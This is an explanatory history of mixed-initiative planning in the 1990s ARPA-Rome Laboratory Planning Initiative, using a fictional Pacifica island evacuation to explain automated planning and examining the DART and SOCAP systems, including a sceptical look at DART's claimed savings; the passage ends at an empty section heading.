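# Mixed-initiative planning in the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative: how people and automated planners shared the work

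## What an automated planner did, and what it could not do alone

An automated planner is an artificial intelligence program that works out which actions, in what order, would reach a goal. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a planner build the plan together. Either can make the next move, and both can change the plan. During the 1990s, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory funded several such systems, mostly for military transport and evacuation problems.

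Automated planners of that period could already produce plans on their own if someone first gave them a complete description of the problem. Most of the argument for involving people concerns the need for that description.

### States, goals and operators

A planner starts from an initial state (the facts that hold at the outset), a goal (the facts that must hold at the end), and a set of operators. Each operator describes a kind of action by its conditions (what must be true before the action can happen) and its effects (what the action makes true or false). A plan is a set of actions, with some ordering among them, that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds.

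The ARPA-Rome researchers shared a fictional test setting, an island called Pacifica. Tate, Brown and colleagues (1994) explain that they invented it because the initiative's large demonstrations used real locations and military data, some of it confidential, while more basic research needed a realistic problem that people could publish and show in public. In the evacuation scenario in *The PRECiS Environment* (Reece, Tate and colleagues, 1994), rebels have disrupted the roads and the government still holds only the airport in the capital, Delta. Seventy-five American forestry specialists are near the town of Abyss with vehicles for 25 of them, 67 students are at Barnacle with no vehicles, and 108 health volunteers are at Calypso with transport for 30. Everyone has to reach Delta and fly out.

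Several projects reused the island. Researchers at Edinburgh ran their O-Plan planner on it, and Dalton's *O-Plan Island-Rescue Demo* put a small version on the web, where visitors could enter the number of evacuees per town, the number of trucks and a time limit. The University of Rochester's *The Pacifica Domain* describes a variant for the TRIPS system in which a hurricane replaces the rebels.

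A simplified example without Calypso shows how a planner works. It has two trucks at Delta, each with room for 50 passengers, the capacity that Tate and colleagues give for a ground transport.

- Initial state: at Abyss, 50 people waiting and 0 safe; at Barnacle, 67 waiting and 0 safe; trucks 1 and 2 at Delta and free.
- Goal: at Abyss, 0 waiting and 50 safe; at Barnacle, 0 waiting and 67 safe.
- Operator "road trip", for a given truck, town and number of people. Conditions: the truck is at Delta and free, that many people are waiting, and they fit in the truck. Effects: the truck belongs to that town until the trip ends and is then free again at Delta; that many people move from "waiting" to "safe".

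This follows Drabble's O-Plan encoding in *O-Plan Project Second Year Demonstration*. The encoding keeps count with a pair of numbers for each town, as in the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river.

### Planning as search

The planner has to search for a plan. Working forwards, it has four possible first moves, since either truck can go to either town. Abyss needs one trip and Barnacle needs two. If every truck loads as many people as it can, the three trips can be ordered in three ways and the trucks assigned to them in eight, so 24 sequences of departures reach the goal. Adding the 78 people who need transport from Calypso raises the number to 960. A third truck raises it to 7,290, even though the problem still leaves out fuel, time and aircraft.

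Drabble had O-Plan search backwards instead. For Barnacle, the search starts from the goal of 0 waiting and 67 safe. A trip carrying 50 could produce that state if 50 had been waiting and 17 safe beforehand. A trip carrying 17 could produce this earlier state if 67 had been waiting and none safe. Those numbers match the initial state, so the search stops with two trips. In the resulting plan, the first truck brings out 17 students and the second brings out 50. The plan is correct, and nothing in the goal as written makes it worse than taking 50 first, but a dispatcher who feared that the road might close would immediately object to moving the smaller group first.

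A plan can also reach the goal but take longer than necessary. The distances in Tate and colleagues' table fit a single ring road through the towns: 50 units from Delta to Calypso, 45 on to Barnacle, 40 on to Abyss and 65 back to Delta. A round trip from Delta is therefore 130 units to Abyss and 190 to Barnacle. If one truck makes both Barnacle trips, it drives 380 units before the job is finished. If the trucks make one Barnacle trip each and one of them also goes to Abyss, the busier truck drives 320. A planner will reliably select the second arrangement only if someone has specified that finishing early matters.

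### The same evacuation as a task hierarchy

Few planners for problems of realistic size search through single actions in this way. O-Plan and SIPE-2, the two that matter most in the ARPA-Rome work, use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning: the planner begins with an abstract task and repeatedly replaces it with a stored pattern of more detailed tasks, until only actions that someone can carry out remain. The evacuation then looks like this:

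- Evacuate the island
  - Clear the towns, in either order or at the same time
    - Evacuate Abyss (50 people)
      - One trip: fuel the truck, drive out, load, drive back, unload
    - Evacuate Barnacle (67 people)
      - Two trips, each with the same five steps
  - When both towns are clear, fly everyone out from Delta

Each line comes from an operator that breaks a task into parts, and a task can have more than one operator. Drabble's demonstration had helicopters as well as trucks, so the planner had to choose between two ways of clearing a town.

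The patterns carry expert knowledge about how such jobs usually go, which greatly reduces the search but also limits the plans the planner can find. If no stored pattern allows one truck to collect people from two towns on one journey, the planner will never propose that, although a human planner looking at the ring road might well do so. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson require any planner that works with people to be able, under human direction, to build, check and reason about plans that it could not have produced by itself.

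### The same evacuation as a partial plan

Stop the planner halfway and it holds a partial plan, an unfinished plan that still allows many completions. For the two towns it might contain only this much:

- One trip goes to Abyss and two go to Barnacle.
- All three trips end before the aircraft leaves.
- Trips that overlap in time use different trucks.

The plan leaves open which truck makes which trip, the order of the trips, and how the 67 students are divided between the two loads. Least-commitment planning means leaving such choices open until something forces them, so that the planner doesn't fix an arbitrary detail early, such as using truck 1 for Abyss, and have to undo it later.

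A partial plan is also convenient for two parties to work on. Tate (1994), in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, treats a plan as a set of constraints on the ways it could still be filled in, and has the user and the program add or relax those constraints together. If an official wants the students out first, they can add "a Barnacle trip leaves before the Abyss trip" as a fourth line without changing anything already in the plan.

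Some researchers doubted that leaving decisions open suited collaboration. In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) argue that people work together faster if someone makes a complete proposal early and the others criticise it, as committees do with a straw man. They call this "look then leap" and contrast it with the "wait and see" of least commitment. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a person's reaction to a concrete proposal still has to be turned into a constraint.

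### What nobody can tell the planner in advance

Ferguson and colleagues describe traditional planning as building a sequence of operators from a fully specified initial situation to a stated goal. They give two reasons why this approach seldom fits real logistics problems.

The description of the initial situation is incomplete, because the situation keeps changing or is too large to write down, and it becomes clear which facts matter only as the plan takes shape. Pacifica has a volcano, and mud sometimes closes the coastal road for days. If mud blocks the direct road between Abyss and Delta, trucks have to go through Barnacle and Calypso, which is 135 units each way, so a round trip to Abyss takes 270. The busier truck then has to drive 460 units under the arrangement that was better before, but still only 380 under the one that was worse, so this one missing fact reverses the choice. Somebody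 could add the state of each road to the description, and then the burst tyres, fuel shortages and blocked towns that Reece and colleagues also list as things that will go wrong, but it is hard to know beforehand how much to include.

Goals are also incomplete. People's priorities change during planning, and they reject plans without giving their reasons. Ferguson and colleagues hold that people make many planning decisions intuitively, on a basis that nobody can usefully quantify. Two decades later, Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017) drew on psychology to make the same point in *Help me make a dinner! Challenges when assisting humans in action planning*. They note that some preferences form only during planning, and that a person's stated preferences may contradict one another. A long interview beforehand would not capture these preferences, and users might give up before planning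 began.

Some human preferences can be written down. The defensible claim is that nobody can write them down completely, for a particular person and a particular problem, before planning starts, and this is enough for the argument. In *Domain Metatheories*, Myers (2000) writes down a fair number of them for a travel-planning program. Camping ranks above motels and motels above hotels for affordability, and the order reverses for comfort. She also says that no such list is the correct one, since students and executives care about different things.

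Gaps in the domain description can produce second-rate plans, and according to Myers, fully automated planners are so brittle that a small omission or error can leave them with no solution at all. She also reports that users are reluctant to hand planning over entirely. Many believe that complex planning needs human experience and creativity, and even with a perfect knowledge base, users often want to take part so that they understand the plan and how it was made.

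Ferguson and colleagues analyzed an hour of recorded conversation between pairs of people solving transport problems. Suggesting courses of action, the part closest to what a traditional planner does, made up 23% of the utterances. Evaluating and comparing options made up 25%, and establishing the state of the world 13%. They call the analysis informal, and an hour of talk is a small sample, so the exact shares are uncertain. The analysis does suggest that a program able only to go from a goal to a plan could not contribute to most of the conversation.

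### Why people need the program

People still needed an automated planner. Ferguson and colleagues consider the plans too large for anyone to handle all the details, and the Pacifica data illustrate the scale. A mechanised infantry brigade in that data set has 4,672 people and 7,433 units of outsize cargo, which only one of the listed aircraft, the C-5, can carry. A C-5 takes 101 units, so the outsize cargo alone needs 74 flights, each requiring a runway and time for loading, refuelling and unloading. Behnke and colleagues cite the classic estimates that human working memory holds about seven items at once, or perhaps only four.

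The flights also compete with one another for landings and take-offs, because Delta has only one usable runway in Drabble's scenario. Aviation fuel on the island may run short, and a tanker flying in more would need the runway too. A program can routinely check such interactions after every change, which is tedious for a person to do.

### What counts as mixed initiative

When a program does all the planning and a person only approves the result, the person has a veto and very little other control. Myers calls such planners "black boxes" because they take in a description and some goals and return a plan. Of the 24 sequences for the two towns, eight begin with Abyss. An official who wants the students fetched first, but can only accept or refuse finished plans, might have to refuse all eight before seeing one that begins with Barnacle. If the official could state that preference as a constraint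 during planning, the planner would rule out all eight at once. Running the planner again with random choices doesn't help much either. Myers points out that the plans will differ, but that the differences are hard to extract and may mean nothing to the user, as when truck 1 and truck 2 change places.

In mixed-initiative planning, the person makes decisions while the plan is being built, and the program can also take the lead by proposing a route, pointing out a delay or asking for a choice. Ferguson and colleagues put the person and the program on "roughly equal ground" as participants in the dialogue, while granting that they are good at different things. Tate allows for a range of arrangements, from the user laying out the plan and the program filling in details to the program planning automatically and occasionally asking the user for a decision marked out in advance. He expected practical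 use to fall in between, with the user and the program each constraining the plan where they are strongest.

This requires things of a planner that the black-box design did not. One is plan stability, Allen and Ferguson's term for changing the plan as little as possible when a person adds a constraint. A program that recomputes the best plan after every remark may return one the person no longer recognises. On Pacifica, such a program would reshuffle the trucks when told that the road was closed, perhaps after the dispatcher had already briefed the drivers. The dispatcher might prefer a slower plan that doesn't change the drivers' instructions.

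A planner that follows a person's instructions to the letter can also make the plan worse. In an example from Behnke and colleagues, a person asks to replace a cream sauce with one made from fond. Making the fond from scratch would delay the whole dinner, so the planner must also change the plan to have the person buy it. Behnke and colleagues favour showing people partial plans because finished ones can overwhelm them, but a planner cannot always tell in reasonable time whether a partial plan can still be completed. A person may therefore work on a plan that turns out to be impossible to complete, which Behnke and colleagues expect to severely harm trust in the system.

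## The ARPA-Rome initiative and its first fielded tool, DART

In December 1989, ARPA sponsored a workshop on whether AI planning could help the military plan and schedule transport. The ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, usually shortened to ARPI, grew out of that workshop. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report of a company that supplied much of the shared software, the initiative began in January 1990, a call for research proposals followed in April, and the participants held their kickoff meeting in February 1991. (The agency has gone back and forth between the names ARPA and DARPA, and accounts of the period use both.)

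Other accounts date the start differently. *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative* (Fowler, Cross and Owens, 1995) gives 1990, while *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) describes three phases of research from 1989 to 1998, with a total commitment of about $66 million, an average of $6.6 million a year. That is roughly a twentieth of the Defense Department's annual spending on AI research, which the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) puts at about $125 million between 1989 and 1994.

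### Who took part

Northrup Fowler of Rome Laboratory and Stephen Cross of ARPA led the initiative, according to Hedberg (2002). Fowler, Cross and Owens write that it aimed to develop a new generation of general tools for planning, scheduling and allocating resources, and to improve planning in crises. For the first three or four years, the military problem it addressed was mostly transport.

BBN describes three tiers of participants. Universities and research institutes, among them Edinburgh, Rochester, Massachusetts and Carnegie Mellon, worked on basic methods. Industrial laboratories, such as those of General Electric, Honeywell and SRI International, combined those methods into larger systems. A third group of projects, run mainly by BBN, SRI and the company ISX, built demonstrations and prototypes for military users. The US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the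 world, and the non-profit company MITRE contributed knowledge of how military planning worked.

At first, the groups' work had little in common. One was adapting an existing planner for an early demonstration, another was trying to define cooperation between automated agents, and a third was writing scheduling algorithms that could handle the size of real deployments. Much of the initiative's infrastructure existed to make this work fit together.

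### From research projects to fielded tools

Once a single project had produced a method, it went into a technology integration experiment. Two or more laboratories connected their programs, predicted the improvement, and then measured the combination against a baseline in what BBN calls a "final exam". BBN lists six experiments in the first round, in 1992. In one, a General Electric program that reasoned from past cases chose military units to fill roles in plans made by SRI's planner. In another, a Carnegie Mellon scheduler checked courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) while they were still rough, so that planners could drop those that needed more transport than was available.

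The most promising software then went into an Integrated Feasibility Demonstration (IFD), a large demonstration on a military problem in front of the people who might use it. Bienkowski (1995), in *Demonstrating the operational feasibility of new technologies*, describes the exchange as running both ways, with technology going to users and their reactions coming back to researchers. There were four IFDs:

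- IFD-1 was DART, a tool for preparing and checking transport plans.
- IFD-2, in early 1992, presented SOCAP, which made military plans with the SIPE-2 planner.
- IFD-3 presented TARGET, a collaborative planning tool built around a shared database of plans.
- IFD-4 presented a tool for planning air campaigns.

The demonstrations were partly meant to persuade military planners. According to a summary of IFD-2 in BBN's report, they were supposed to show planners how new software could shorten their work or give them more and better plans. A successful IFD was good evidence that several research programs could run together on a realistic problem, but much weaker evidence that a planning staff would do better with the software than without it, because no second staff worked on the same problem with its usual tools.

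Some of the software went into regular use. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, report that the Air Force used the air campaign tool in major exercises in Korea and Europe, and to plan the enforcement of no-fly zones after the Gulf War. The tool led human planners through the necessary steps, tied each step to an objective and flagged missing parts. They judge that the initiative's most directly deployable results were in scheduling, above all Carnegie Mellon's Barrel Allocator, which the Air Mobility Command used to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. Requests usually exceeded the aircraft available, so no schedule could satisfy every constraint. A human planner with information the program lacked, for instance that a requirement was not critical, could relax that requirement and see the resulting schedule.

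BBN's own example is an airlift scheduler for the Air Force in the Pacific, built in close cooperation with the schedulers there. BBN reported that it cut hours of daily work to minutes and let the staff consider more alternatives. Neither Garvey's account nor BBN's is independent, because Garvey helped manage the initiative and BBN built the Pacific tool. In both accounts, the software that reached the field helped people write plans or matched given tasks to given aircraft. Planners that automatically choose the actions a goal requires, like those in the previous section, were much less prominent.

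### The Common Prototyping Environment

Dozens of researchers at many sites needed military data, but few could get it. BBN and ISX built the Common Prototyping Environment so that each group would not have to collect the data and write the supporting software itself. One of its two parts was a repository at Rome Laboratory that participants could reach over the internet. The repository eventually held more than 300 items: programs, sample databases, descriptions of military problems, and the Pacifica island scenario.

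The other half, released in May 1993, was a testbed. It let programs on computers in different cities work on one planning problem by exchanging messages in a common language for describing plans, forces and places. Programs with the same function used the same messages, so a researcher could replace one with another without rewriting the rest.

The researcher first chose the programs for each trial and attached meters, which BBN nicknames "alligator clips", at points inside the programs or on the messages between them. The researcher then ran the trials and passed the readings to a statistics package from the University of Massachusetts. One experiment compared Tachyon and TMM, two programs that check whether the timing constraints in a plan are consistent. SOCAP built the same plan with each in turn, calling the timing program twice at every level of detail, and the meters recorded how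 long each process took. The second release, in February 1994, could generate a set of trials at once. In BBN's example, two transport simulators, two deployment plans and two situations produce eight trials.

The testbed was meant to measure the speed and effectiveness of new techniques, alone and in combination. The design was sound for that purpose, since one component changed while the others stayed fixed. But the experiments BBN describes compare programs with other programs. None of them timed a person working with a planner or compared the plans people made with and without one, so the results have little bearing on how people and planners should share the work.

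The initiative took up that subject gradually. Its 1991 roadmap listed plan steering, in which a person or program adjusts a plan while others carry it out, among the developments for 1996. Mark Burstein of BBN and Drew McDermott chaired a working group on mixed-initiative planning, which first met at Yale in November 1993. In *Handbook of Evaluation for the ARPA/Rome Lab Planning Initiative*, Cohen, Dean and colleagues (1994) collected examples of evaluation methods already in use. They noted that officials, scientists and users had different goals for the initiative, and offered the handbook as a basis for discussing those goals.

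### How DART came into use

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, came before nearly all of this. BBN, ISX and Ascent Technologies began work on it soon after January 1990, as a quick demonstration of what knowledge-based software could do for the Transportation Command. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, who wrote its *Final Functional Description*, came from BBN, SRA and MITRE.

The team demonstrated the idea to the Command on 25 July and 3 August 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. BBN installed a first version of the software from 13 to 17 August, and shortly afterwards the project shifted to supporting Desert Shield, the movement of American forces to Saudi Arabia. Hedberg says the tool arrived about halfway through that operation, which is compatible with BBN's account of intense development through the autumn and winter after the August installation. BBN claims only that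 planners used DART for "portions" of the operation.

### What the program computed and what the staff decided

DART's main input was a file of Time Phased Force Deployment Data, the military database that represents a transport plan. Its records list the units to move, their home bases, the staging areas where they must arrive, and the timing of the moves. Other records cover the support units and the supplies that follow the first troops. Someone had to decide all of this before DART could analyse the plan.

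The program then estimated whether the available transport could carry out the plan. The Transportation Command's version used a simulation model called RAPIDSIM. BBN and Carnegie Mellon also wrote a research simulator, the Prototype Feasibility Estimator, that gave very similar results.

The Pacifica data from the previous section illustrate such a check. The brigade's outsize cargo needs 74 flights by C-5 aircraft. Suppose the plan requires all of it to arrive within five days, but the airport at Delta can handle only ten C-5s a day. A simulation would show 50 loads arriving by the end of day five, a shortfall of 24, and the last four arriving on day eight, three days late.

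The staff, rather than the simulation, had to decide what to do about the delay. They could accept the later date, send part of the cargo by sea, hold back another unit to free some landings, or deploy a smaller force. Each option had military consequences that the database did not record. After choosing one, they could edit the plan and run the check again.

DART did this part of the work faster than the staff could before. BBN reports that the workstations were credited with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. Fikes and Garvey, citing a 2015 DARPA publication, report that the time for feasibility estimates fell from four days to hours. BBN's figure is more cautious and dates from closer to the events, but BBN helped build the tool. Neither account describes how the times were measured, how many plans the measurement covered, or whether the plans got better.

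Even the smaller saving could matter a good deal. A staff that cuts the time for an analysis from three days to one can check a plan nine times in nine days instead of three times. Most of DART's practical value probably came from these extra chances to find a problem and try another remedy.

### How much of DART was automated planning

Very little of DART was automated planning in the sense of the previous section. Fikes and Garvey describe it as a combination of expert analysis routines and database systems for evaluating "human-authored logistics plans". BBN gives it a somewhat larger role, saying that it let transport planners "rapidly generate, evaluate and modify" plans, but in that account the human planners still generate the plans. Neither account suggests that the program started from a goal and searched through operators for a way to reach it.

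The next demonstration supports this reading. To show automated plan generation, the initiative used SOCAP to make the plan and DART to check it. SOCAP's output named only the major forces, whereas DART needed the full deployment database, so BBN and ISX wrote another program that looked up each force's component units in a library and added support units and supplies by rule. BBN also had to extend its simulator to report transport problems back to SOCAP.

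The dates also make it very unlikely that DART came from the research projects the initiative itself funded. The call for proposals went out only in April 1990, and the participants did not hold their kickoff meeting until DART had been through most of the operation. Tate describes DART as a result of advanced planning technologies and representations from the research community whose work his volume presents, which may well be true of ideas that were already in circulation.

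DART is good evidence that a military staff in a crisis will adopt software that quickly tests their own plans. It provides little evidence about whether they would accept plans made by a machine, or guide them well, since the staff made the plans themselves.

### The claim that DART repaid 30 years of AI research

Accounts of the initiative often repeat the claim that DART paid back decades of spending on AI research. Tate writes that the use of DART in the Gulf War repaid all US government investment in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years, and attributes this to a Commerce Department report of August 1994. Drabble (1997), reporting on the 1996 planning conference in Edinburgh, gives the claim in nearly the same words.

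The Commerce Department wrote in its assessment that DART "reportedly more than offset" the money ARPA had put into AI research over the previous 30 years. Tate's version of the claim omits "reportedly" and replaces ARPA's spending with that of the whole government. Hedberg credits the claim to Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, which would make it the agency's own estimate of the return on its money.

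The assessment does not give the amount saved, the total for the 30 years, or a source for the report. It does give a figure for another program, which cut the work of arranging cargo inside aircraft from about a week to about an hour. Tate and Drabble give no figures for DART either, and Fikes and Garvey write only of "significant savings". No published accounting appears to support either form of the claim.

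The savings would have to be large. The Commerce Department estimates that federal spending on AI research was about $150 million a year from 1989 to 1994, or $300 million for the first two years. ARPA's share is harder to determine, but Fikes and Garvey note that in 1983 the agency committed $1 billion over ten years to a single programme in machine intelligence, though some of that went to things other than AI research in the narrow sense. Faster analysis could not have saved that much in planning staff's wages, so the savings would have had to come from the deployment itself, through fewer flights, fewer chartered ships or less wasted cargo space. An operation on this scale may have offered such savings, but crediting them to DART would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without it.

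GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that deliveries of troops and supplies lagged behind what the Central Command required. The Transportation Command had largely caught up before the fighting started, helped by more than five months without hostilities. The lag might have been worse without DART, so it doesn't show that the program failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's statement that DART "solved the logistical nightmare" of the deployment. That statement also goes further than BBN's modest claim about portions of the operation. Hedberg quotes General Norman Schwarzkopf praising the logistics community in April 1991 and gives the program part of the credit, but the quoted words do not mention DART.

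The Commerce Department also had an interest in the repayment claim. Its assessment warned that cuts in defence spending were damaging American AI research, and a spectacular return on past spending helped that case. The assessment acknowledged that nobody collected comprehensive data on the government's use of AI, so the claim is best treated as an unverified estimate by interested parties.

### Who paid for the later systems

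Tate's 1996 volume contains one paper from each group or project in the initiative, so its table of contents, published by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 1996), is a fair guide to what the initiative supported. It lists papers on SOCAP, O-Plan, plan steering, advisable planning, and building and revising force deployment plans. The later work with Prodigy and ForMAT was also about building and revising such plans.

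The contracts for the two largest planners confirm this. SRI International's *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* reports that the SOCAP work was done under a Rome Laboratory contract that was part of the initiative. Rome Laboratory also supported O-Plan from 1989 to 1995, though O-Plan predated the initiative and Hitachi Europe paid for some of its scheduling work.

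The University of Rochester took part in the initiative, but the evaluation of its TRAINS-96 program, which let people plan train routes by talking with it, credits the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

CPEF, which combined planning, execution and repair under human direction, belonged to a separate DARPA programme named after the Joint Forces Air Component Commander, the senior air commander in a major campaign. That programme started in 1996 and aimed to cut the time needed to respond to a new mission from days to hours or minutes. Fikes and Garvey report that its demonstrations indicated this was feasible, but that most of the results never went directly into service because adapting existing military systems to them would have been costly and risky.

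## SOCAP: military plans from the SIPE-2 planner

DART tested plans that people had already written, whereas SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, generated plans itself and let an officer choose among options as the plan developed. SRI International built SOCAP around SIPE-2, a planner that David Wilkins had developed there during the 1980s. *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes SOCAP as a prototype that combined the planner with a colour map display.

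Most of the officer's choices were ones that SIPE-2 could also make by itself, so SOCAP is easiest to understand from the planner up.

### How SIPE-2 expands a plan

SIPE-2 is an HTN planner. It works through a plan one level of detail at a time, and normally expands every goal at one level before it starts on the next. Wilkins (1990), in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?*, sets out the format of its operators. Here is how an operator for clearing a town on Pacifica might look in that format (the example is only an illustration, and SRI did not use it):

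- Purpose, the goal that the operator can achieve: the town is clear.
- Precondition: the road from Delta is open, and the people waiting need two truckloads.
- Arguments, the variables that stand for particular things: a town, truck A and truck B.
- Plot, the actions or more detailed goals that replace the original goal: truck A makes a trip to the town and truck B makes a trip to the town, in either order or at the same time.
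- Resources, which only one action can use at a time: truck A and truck B.

Suppose the plan so far contains two goals, "clear Abyss" and "clear Barnacle", with no order between them. With the same evacuees as before and the same two 50-seat trucks, one round of expansion goes like this:

1. SIPE-2 takes up the goal "clear Barnacle". If the students had already reached Delta, the program would plan no action, and would keep the goal in the plan only as a reminder that this fact must stay true.
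2. It looks for operators whose purpose matches the goal, perhaps one that uses trucks and one that uses helicopters, and tests their preconditions. It tries them in an order of preference set by whoever wrote them.
3. It replaces the goal with the plot of the chosen operator, so the plan now contains two trips to Barnacle.
4. It posts constraints on the variables instead of picking trucks immediately. Each variable must stand for a truck, and that truck must have enough seats. Later decisions can add constraints until only one candidate remains.
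5. It expands "clear Abyss" in the same way, into a single trip. The level is now complete, and SIPE-2 runs its critics, routines that check the whole plan for conflicts. Three trips with no order between them need three trucks, and there are only two. To repair the plan, SIPE-2 adds an ordering link, which makes one trip wait until another has finished.

Any of six links would remove this conflict, because any two of the three trips can share a truck and either can go first. Four of the links give the faster arrangement, and the other two send one truck to Barnacle twice, which takes longer. SIPE-2, as SOCAP first used it, could not prefer the faster arrangement because it could not reason about how long actions took. In *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, an account from the laboratory that sponsored the work, Skidmore reports that SOCAP attached dates to actions but SIPE-2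 ignored them. Two operations dated 24 and 26 could therefore appear in a plan with no order between them.

The critics run at the end of a level because checking everything at every step would take too long. Wilkins points out that 52 actions with no order between them can be arranged in as many ways as a deck of cards. SIPE-2 therefore tests a condition by looking for just one ordering in which the condition could hold, without committing the plan to that ordering. Suppose a repair crew will close the Abyss road at some point. A trip to Abyss passes the test because it could leave before the crew arrives. If another part of the plan requires the trip to leave afterwards, the plan is wrong until a critic finds the conflict.

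Wilkins says these temporarily invalid plans caused no trouble in practice. However, if a person inspects the plan in the middle of a level, it may contain a conflict that the program hasn't found yet.

### What the officer could decide

According to Skidmore, SOCAP was meant to help the staff of the regional commander. In a crisis, the commander and his staff decide which forces to use and how, before the Transportation Command works out how to move them. DART didn't help the commander's staff, who still built their plans by hand, and Skidmore says no part of the military was using a planner that generated plans.

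SOCAP planned both employment (what the forces do when they arrive) and deployment (how they get there). It started from lists of enemy threats, available forces and transport, and from the user's goals and constraints, such as limits on troop numbers or on which countries' airspace aircraft could cross. At the first level of planning, the user or the program selected a type of mission, such as a show of force. SOCAP then created a separate goal for each enemy threat in its database. At the next level, each goal became a military operation by a particular unit, plus a goal of getting that unit to the right place in time. The remaining levels filled in the movements.

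In *SOCAP*, Desimone writes that users could change their share of the choices during planning, from none to all. The table combines his account with the features that SRI International had added by the end of the project in 1995.

| Decision | What the user could do | What SIPE-2 did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator to use for a goal | Pick from a list of operators that could achieve it | Tried operators in their writers' order of preference |
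| Which force or location to use | Pick one that met the constraints, or insist on a favoured unit | Narrowed the candidates and selected one |
| How to settle a conflict over a resource | Assign a different resource, change the timing, or leave the ordering to the next level | Added an ordering link |
| Which goal to expand next | Pick the goal | Expanded all the goals at the current level |
| What the problem was | Add or delete goals, and edit facts about the situation | Worked from the goals and facts it already had |

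Users could not pick the next goal at first, but SRI added that option while adapting SIPE-2 to let people edit plans. Users could also return to an earlier decision, choose differently and keep both plans for comparison, which matters to a staff that has to offer its commander several courses of action.

The interface made these choices manageable. According to Skidmore, SIPE-2 on its own offered so many options that only experts could follow them, and it hid the information showing which candidates were suitable. SOCAP listed only the candidates that met the constraints. It also displayed the constraints, so an officer could check them to see why a brigade was missing from the list.

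SOCAP could produce a complete plan without any choices from the user. Wilkins notes that SIPE-2 stopped as soon as it had a valid plan, and that good plans depended on the preferences written into the operators. An officer who left every choice to the program was in effect accepting the choices of the engineers who wrote the operators, probably without knowing what they were.

The engineers had also made some planning decisions that the menus did not offer to users. SOCAP assigned a friendly unit to each enemy threat separately. Desimone complains that when several small enemy forces were close together, it could not treat them as a single threat for one larger unit to counter. An officer would see that possibility immediately on a map, but SOCAP had no operation for merging the goals. SRI's final report lists the shortcomings found in its early work with SIPE-2, and this is the only one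 the project never addressed.

### The second feasibility demonstration

For the second IFD, SRI showed SOCAP at the US Central Command in Tampa and at the Pentagon. The scenario came from the Armed Forces Staff College, where officers used it for teaching. The mission was to protect a country's territory against hostile neighbours, with land, sea and air forces operating at the same time.

According to Desimone, the knowledge base contained 200 to 250 classes and objects with 15 to 20 properties each, about 1,200 further facts, and 50 to 100 operators. The finished plans contained 100 to 200 actions.

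The demonstration also showed that when a plan failed DART's check, a change high up in the SOCAP plan could fix the transport problem. On Pacifica, the staff could go back to the choice of force, pick a lighter unit than the brigade, and have the program work out the new movements.

Skidmore concludes that SOCAP had shown that AI planning could speed up crisis planning and give commanders time to consider more alternatives, but neither she, Desimone nor SRI's final report gives planning times. The closest figures come from a different problem, scheduling bottling at a large brewery, for which Wilkins used SIPE-2. With about 2,000 facts and 40 operators, it produced plans of some 250 actions in three and a half minutes. SOCAP's plans were of a similar size, so a few minutes of computing seems plausible. Officers also spent time making their choices and getting the data into the system, which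 may well have taken longer.

Officers' reactions survive only as general impressions passed on by SRI and Rome Laboratory. Military planners liked the map display, which showed where forces were on each day of the operation. Skidmore says that operational users wanted to be in charge of planning and did not want a computer to tell them how to conduct a campaign. Desimone reports that most of the planners who saw SOCAP asked for help with writing and changing operators. These planners wanted some control over which options the program could offer, as well as the right to choose among them.

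SRI wrote in its own summary that the demonstrations showed the feasibility "but not the operational effectiveness" of using SOCAP for large military plans.

The transport example is the closest thing to evidence that the users' choices made the plans better, since a plan failed a test and a high-level change fixed the problem. But it was one example in a staged demonstration, and a plan can have enough ships and aircraft without being a good way to defend a country.

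SOCAP was well suited to a comparison of automatic planning with planning guided by people. SRI could have had it plan the same crisis automatically and then with several officers making the choices, and asked other officers to judge the plans without knowing which was which. None of the accounts describes such a test. Desimone also wanted a combat simulator that could compare courses of action, and he acknowledged that SRI had tested SOCAP on only one scenario.

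### The air campaign experiment

In 1994 SRI connected SOCAP to the Air Campaign Planning Tool, an ISX program that guided human planners through preparing an air campaign. SRI and ISX wanted to automate the step of turning broad air objectives into specific tasks. SRI estimated in its proposal that this step took more than half the effort in a typical campaign plan, and said it was often tedious.

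The scenario was an attack across a demilitarised zone by a country to the north. In the first phase of the response, pilots could not strike within five kilometres of a civilian population centre, attack troop concentrations or hit anything more than 200 kilometres from the zone. A second phase, in case of a major ground attack, relaxed these rules. SOCAP had to find tasks that met the objectives in each phase and check constraints that users of the tool had been checking themselves.

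SRI ran SOCAP in automatic mode for this experiment. The user entered objectives, SOCAP generated all the plans it could, and the tool displayed the alternative tasks for each objective. The officer now chose from the results after the planning was done.

This arrangement created a problem, because the tool treated each objective as independent while SIPE-2 planned for all of them together. Destroying an air defence site might help with several targets, so a task chosen for one objective could depend on a task chosen for another. SRI handled the possible combinations as follows:

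- If the user selected nothing, SIPE-2 used its default plan.
- If the user selected tasks for some objectives only, SIPE-2 filled in the rest from the default plan, unless the selected tasks required something else.
- If a later selection conflicted with what an earlier one required, SIPE-2 ignored the later one and displayed a warning.

In SRI's hardest test case, SIPE-2 found three plans for eight objectives, and the selections took one task from each plan. SIPE-2 then had to assemble a fourth plan containing all three tasks. This was a technical achievement that let a user combine parts of different plans without breaking the connections between tasks. The rule for conflicts is harder to defend because it gave priority to whatever the user had chosen first, so an early decision about a minor objective could block a later decision about a major one.

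### What the evaluation found

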